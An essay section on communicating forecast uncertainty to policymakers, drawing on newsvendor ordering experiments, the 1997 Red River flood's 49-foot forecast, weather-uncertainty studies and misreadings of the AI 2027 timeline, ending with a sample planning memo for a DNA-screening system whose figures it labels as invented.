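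Suppose four events are equally likely to open the next policy window. A specialist has a 60% chance of shaping policy if its event occurs and no chance otherwise, while a generalist has a 10% chance whichever event occurs. If four specialists each prepare for a different event, there is a 60% chance that one succeeds. With four generalists, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%, assuming their chances are independent. If all four specialists prepare for the same event, the chance is 24% on the same assumption. Leicht's advice depends on organisations making different bets, and those that share funders, friends and forecasts will tend to make similar ones. A ministry can't follow the advice, because it has to deal with whichever event occurs.

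## Presenting a forecast to the people who decide

Leicht complains that people ignore forecasts in their policy work. Even those who use a forecast may take only its middle value, although they can see the whole range. Experiments on a much simpler decision suggest that most people lean towards the middle even when they know the probabilities.

### Ordering too close to the average

A regulator who hires investigators before she knows how many incidents will come has the same problem as a shopkeeper who orders stock once, before a short selling season. Researchers call it the newsvendor problem. Schweitzer and Cachon (2000), in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, asked 34 business students at Duke University to order an imaginary product. Each unit sold for 12 francs, an invented currency, and leftovers were worthless. The students knew that demand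 was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Before ordering, they could look up the probability of each profit level for any order size.

Each student placed 15 orders when a wodget cost 3 francs and 15 when it cost 9. At the lower cost, each missed sale forgoes 9 francs of profit and each leftover loses 3, so the critical ratio is 9/12 and the best order is the 75th percentile of demand, 225. At the higher cost, the ratio is 3/12 and the best order is 75. Mean and median demand are both 150.

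Davis and Flicker repeated the experiment in 2021 with 40 people at Cornell University and 40 at the University of Texas at Dallas (*Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, 2023). They registered their plan in advance and used the original instructions with small changes. The table gives the average orders.

| | Best order | Original experiment | Cornell | Dallas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
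| Wodgets cost 3 francs | 225 | 177 | 196 | 178 |
| Wodgets cost 9 francs | 75 | 134 | 131 | 135 |

People in all three groups ordered too few of the wodgets worth stocking heavily and too many of the others. According to Schweitzer and Cachon, the original students' average order lost them about 5% of the expected profit at the lower wodget cost and 61% at the higher one.

These errors go in opposite directions, which rules out several explanations. Someone who dislikes risk or waste would order too few wodgets in both cases, and someone who hates running out would order too many in both. In a second experiment, Schweitzer and Cachon gave some students a demand range of 901 to 1,200, in which no order could lose money. A leading theory holds that people avoid risk when they expect gains and seek it when they expect losses, so it predicts that these students would order less than the best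 amount. They still ordered too many of the expensive wodgets, averaging 1,022 when the best order was 975.

Two explanations fitted all the results. The students may have started from average demand and adjusted too little, or they may have disliked any gap between their order and the demand that followed, whether the order was too high or too low. A person who minds every unit of that gap equally is adding to the profit calculation the loss function that makes the median the best plan. Other researchers have since proposed more explanations, which Rudi and Drake summarise. People may move their orders towards the latest demand, or they may make random errors, which would pull the average order towards the middle because an order of 225 has more room below it than above. Later evidence suggests that random error can't fully explain the results.

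Demand was symmetric, so these experiments can't show whether people lean towards the median or the mean. The result is worrying either way, because the best plan may be far from both.

Practice barely changed the average order over the rounds, and the students in the second experiment had taken a course that taught the correct solution. Davis and Flicker cite later studies in which the bias survived a hundred rounds of ordering and in which professional purchasing managers showed it too. But Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a recent paper, co-written by Deck, titled "Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions". Even if experience does correct the bias, a ministry preparing for a dangerous AI capability gets little experience, because it makes the decision perhaps once and learns the outcome years later.

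Suppose the agency that supervises AI models makes the same mistake. The median forecast for 2028 is 165 models, but if a shortfall is nine times as bad as idle capacity, the agency should plan for 267. In the original experiment, students ordering the cheaper wodgets moved 36% of the way from average demand to the best order. If the agency did the same, it would plan for about 202 models. Its average loss would be about 200 points, compared with 307 for the median plan and 146 for the best one. Knowing the range would help the agency, but it would still lose over a third more than with the best plan.

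### Forty-nine feet

The 1997 Red River flood, which Savage uses as an example of the flaw of averages, is a well-documented case of people treating a median forecast as a maximum. At the end of February, the National Weather Service forecast that the river at East Grand Forks, across from Grand Forks, would crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell and at 49 feet if a normal amount did. It gave no figure for a wet spring.

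The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery*, part of the agency's later review of its own performance, reports that the river reached or passed the higher of the two figures in 6 of 12 spring outlooks since 1980. The 49-foot figure was therefore roughly a median, with about an even chance that the river would go higher.

Few people understood it that way. Interviews with local decision makers in May 1997 found that some had read the two figures as the lowest and highest possible crests, some had taken 49 feet as exact, and others had allowed for an error of between one and six feet. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues* quotes these findings from an analysis by Roger Pielke, who also wrote a journal article on the flood, *Who decides?* (1999). On 8 April the local newspaper reported that experts were forecasting a "maximum" crest of 49 feet.

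The forecast then changed quickly, as a timeline from the National Weather Service records.

| Date in 1997 | Forecast crest | River level at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 13 April | 49 feet | 42.8 feet on the last day |
| 14 April | 50 feet | 43.7 feet |
| 17 April, evening | 51.5 to 52 feet | 50.9 feet |
| 18 April, morning | 53 feet | 52.0 feet |
| 18 April, evening | 54 feet | 52.6 feet |

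The cities had raised their dikes to 52 feet, according to the North Dakota Department of Mineral Resources, so they had a margin of three feet above the outlook. The levees failed when the river was between 51.6 and 53 feet, and it later crested at 54.35 feet. The National Weather Service (1998) estimated the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion, while Savage gives $2 billion.

Several things made the 49-foot forecast look more certain than it was. Forecasters repeated it for more than six weeks. It was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 record, a flood that Grand Forks had survived, so it reassured people who should have been alarmed. At the start of April the river model predicted a peak well below 49 feet, but the forecasters were reluctant to lower their number. Then a blizzard brought one to three inches of precipitation. The forecast had assumed normal rain and snow, which no longer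 held, but they kept quoting 49 feet for another week while they collected new data.

The small increases that followed also did harm, because each one encouraged crews to add another foot to the levees until it was too late to switch to protecting critical buildings and the higher neighbourhoods.

With a published range, officials would have known in March that their dikes might fail, which was a reason to prepare evacuations and move equipment early. The range might still not have saved the levees, because past forecasts had been off by about 10%, which would have put its upper end near 54 feet, slightly below the actual crest. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* attributes about 3.8 feet of the error to how water levels responded to a record flow, including the effects of the river's gentle slope and the city's bridges. The single forecast figure was also useful, because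 the US Army Corps of Engineers used it to obtain $8 million for early work on flood defences.

Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, faults both forecasters and officials for committing to the outcome they thought most likely without adequately considering the worst case. Residents mostly blamed the forecasters. Ten years after the flood, the Associated Press's *Lessons from the flood* (2007) described the insults about the 49-foot forecast that people had spray-painted on their ruined homes.

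The Weather Service's review recommended publishing the probability of exceeding each level. By 2009 the agency's spring outlook did this, giving a 50% chance that the river would reach 38.6 feet at Fargo, according to MPR News' *Forecasters project major Red River flooding* (2009). The daily forecasts changed more slowly. *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management* (Hoss, 2013) reported that emergency managers still received single water levels for the next four days, which could be off by up to several feet. The forecasts also tended to be too low, more so at longer lead times.

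### Whether a range improves decisions

People who use flood forecasts disagree about whether they want ranges. When the Weather Service's reviewers asked, some wanted a single best estimate and some wanted a full set of probabilities. Others wanted a range only if it was narrow, about two feet, which would have required the forecasters to claim more knowledge than they had. Some said they would use only the highest value in a range, so they would always plan for that value, however much the extra protection cost.

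In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), the psychologists Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had volunteers play the manager of a road maintenance company, who had to decide whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty if they froze. Some saw only the forecast overnight temperature, while others also saw how uncertain it was. Those who saw the uncertainty salted more often when it was worthwhile and less often when it wasn't. They also trusted the forecast more, and larger forecast errors harmed their decisions less.

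Showing only one end of a range can mislead people more than showing only the median. In Joslyn, Savelli and Nadav-Greenberg's *Reducing Probabilistic Weather Forecasts to the Worst-Case Scenario* (2011), students who saw only the worst-case value had a more biased idea of the coming weather than students who saw both ends of an 80% interval or students who saw only the median. An analyst who worries that a minister will fixate on the median therefore shouldn't replace it with the 90th percentile alone. Graphics can mislead too. In a 2013 study, Savelli and Joslyn found that some people who saw a temperature interval drawn as a graphic mistook its ends for the day's high and low.

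Probabilities helped the road managers, but the students ordering wodgets had even fuller information and still chose badly, probably because they faced a different kind of decision. A road manager only needs to compare one probability with one ratio of costs. The students had to turn a whole distribution into an order quantity, and they got that step wrong.

Schweitzer and Cachon's main remedy is for managers to supply only the forecast, which a fixed rule then converts into an order. For example, a firm could work out the right percentile from its costs and ask the manager only for demand at that percentile. They warn that managers who know about the rule may shade their forecasts to get the order they want. A ministry has the same risk with its forecasters, and can reduce it by collecting the percentiles before anyone discusses the costs and by later scoring the forecasts against what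 happened.

The evidence for this comes mostly from students and other volunteers making quick, low-stakes decisions. It supports giving officials probabilities, but it can't show how a cabinet would use them in a one-off decision.

### A year in the title

An AI forecast given as a single number can mislead people, as the 49-foot forecast did. In his Forethought essay, Ord writes that almost everyone would take a forecast of "4 years" to mean three to five years, even if the forecaster's range were as wide as Kokotajlo's.

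*AI 2027* has a year in its title, so everyone who mentions the scenario repeats the year. According to Ord, the title dates from when 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace people in nearly all remote jobs. When the scenario came out, its authors' medians were all later, and 2027 served to illustrate how an early arrival might go. Ord says many media outlets still reported the year as a sharp prediction. He expects that if 2027 passes without such AI, people will dismiss the scenario's authors, and perhaps everyone who worries about AI risk.

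Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem wrong about half the time to readers who take her median dates as promises. If she gives a median date for each of twenty events, about ten of them will not have happened by their dates.

Readers could also make the opposite mistake. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If one arrives then, readers may take the 2025 scenario as a correct prediction of the year, but it described one early path, and its authors thought later dates quite likely.

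Policymakers can also misread the range. Ord imagines a smart policymaker who hears Kokotajlo's full distribution and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when powerful AI will come. Ord thinks this undersells the forecast but is still a better summary than "4 years". It isn't good enough for planning, though, because someone who hears "no idea" may feel free to assume any date. A forecast is harder to dismiss when it is presented with the decision it affects. For example, an official can act on "There is a one-in-five chance that this arrives before our safeguard could be ready."

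### A one-page memo

The memo below, dated January 2027, puts the forecast and the decision on one page. Every figure in it is invented. It concerns a government deciding whether to build a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which would make it harder to misuse AI to produce a virus.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A model on public sale passes an agreed test of whether it can help a novice make a dangerous virus |
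| Forecast | 10th percentile: January 2028; median: January 2031; 90th percentile: January 2042 |
| Assumption | No government slows AI development |
| Time to build the system | Two years, with little doubt because the design exists |
| Cost of being late | $60 million a year in average extra harm |
| Cost of being early | $15 million a year in upkeep |
| Percentile planned for | The 20th, which is January 2029, because 15/(60 + 15) is 20% |
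| Break-even probability | Waiting a year is better only if the chance of arrival by mid-2029 is below 20%; the forecast gives 28% |
| Decision | Start building now |
| Review | January 2028, or at once if a model passes the test or the assumption fails |

The entry on the break-even probability compares starting now with waiting a year, which would make the system ready in January 2030 instead of January 2029. Suppose the forecasters put the chance of arrival at 20% by the first date and 35% by the second, an average of about 28% over the year. Waiting then has a 72% chance of saving $15 million and a 28% chance of costing $60 million, an average loss of about $6 million. Aiming for the median date, January 2031, would lose about $22 million on average compared with starting now. To justify waiting, an official who thinks the forecasters are too alarmed would have to argue that the chance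 of arrival by mid-2029 is below 20%.

If the two costs were swapped, the same form would recommend the 80th percentile, and building could wait.

Forecasters should fill in the dates and the assumption, and the official who will answer for the result should fill in the costs and sign the decision. Pielke recommended a similar division after the flood, with local decision makers responsible for fighting floods and the Weather Service staying out of decisions about how much risk a community should face. *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction* (Wahl, 2007) also treats responsibility for the use of a forecast as separate from the forecast's quality.

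A written reason for the chosen percentile also protects the official afterwards. If the capability arrives in 2040, the screening system will have been ready for eleven years, and critics will call it a waste. The memo will show that she expected to be early more often than late. If she is drawn to the median partly because she fears looking wrong in hindsight, having that record will make it easier for her to resist.

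The last line of the memo is meant to keep people from quoting an outdated forecast. In April 1997 forecasters kept quoting 49 feet after the blizzard had made the assumption behind it false. Under the memo, if something breaks the forecast's assumption, such as an international agreement to slow AI development, the forecasters review the forecast early, and nobody should quote January 2031 until they have finished.
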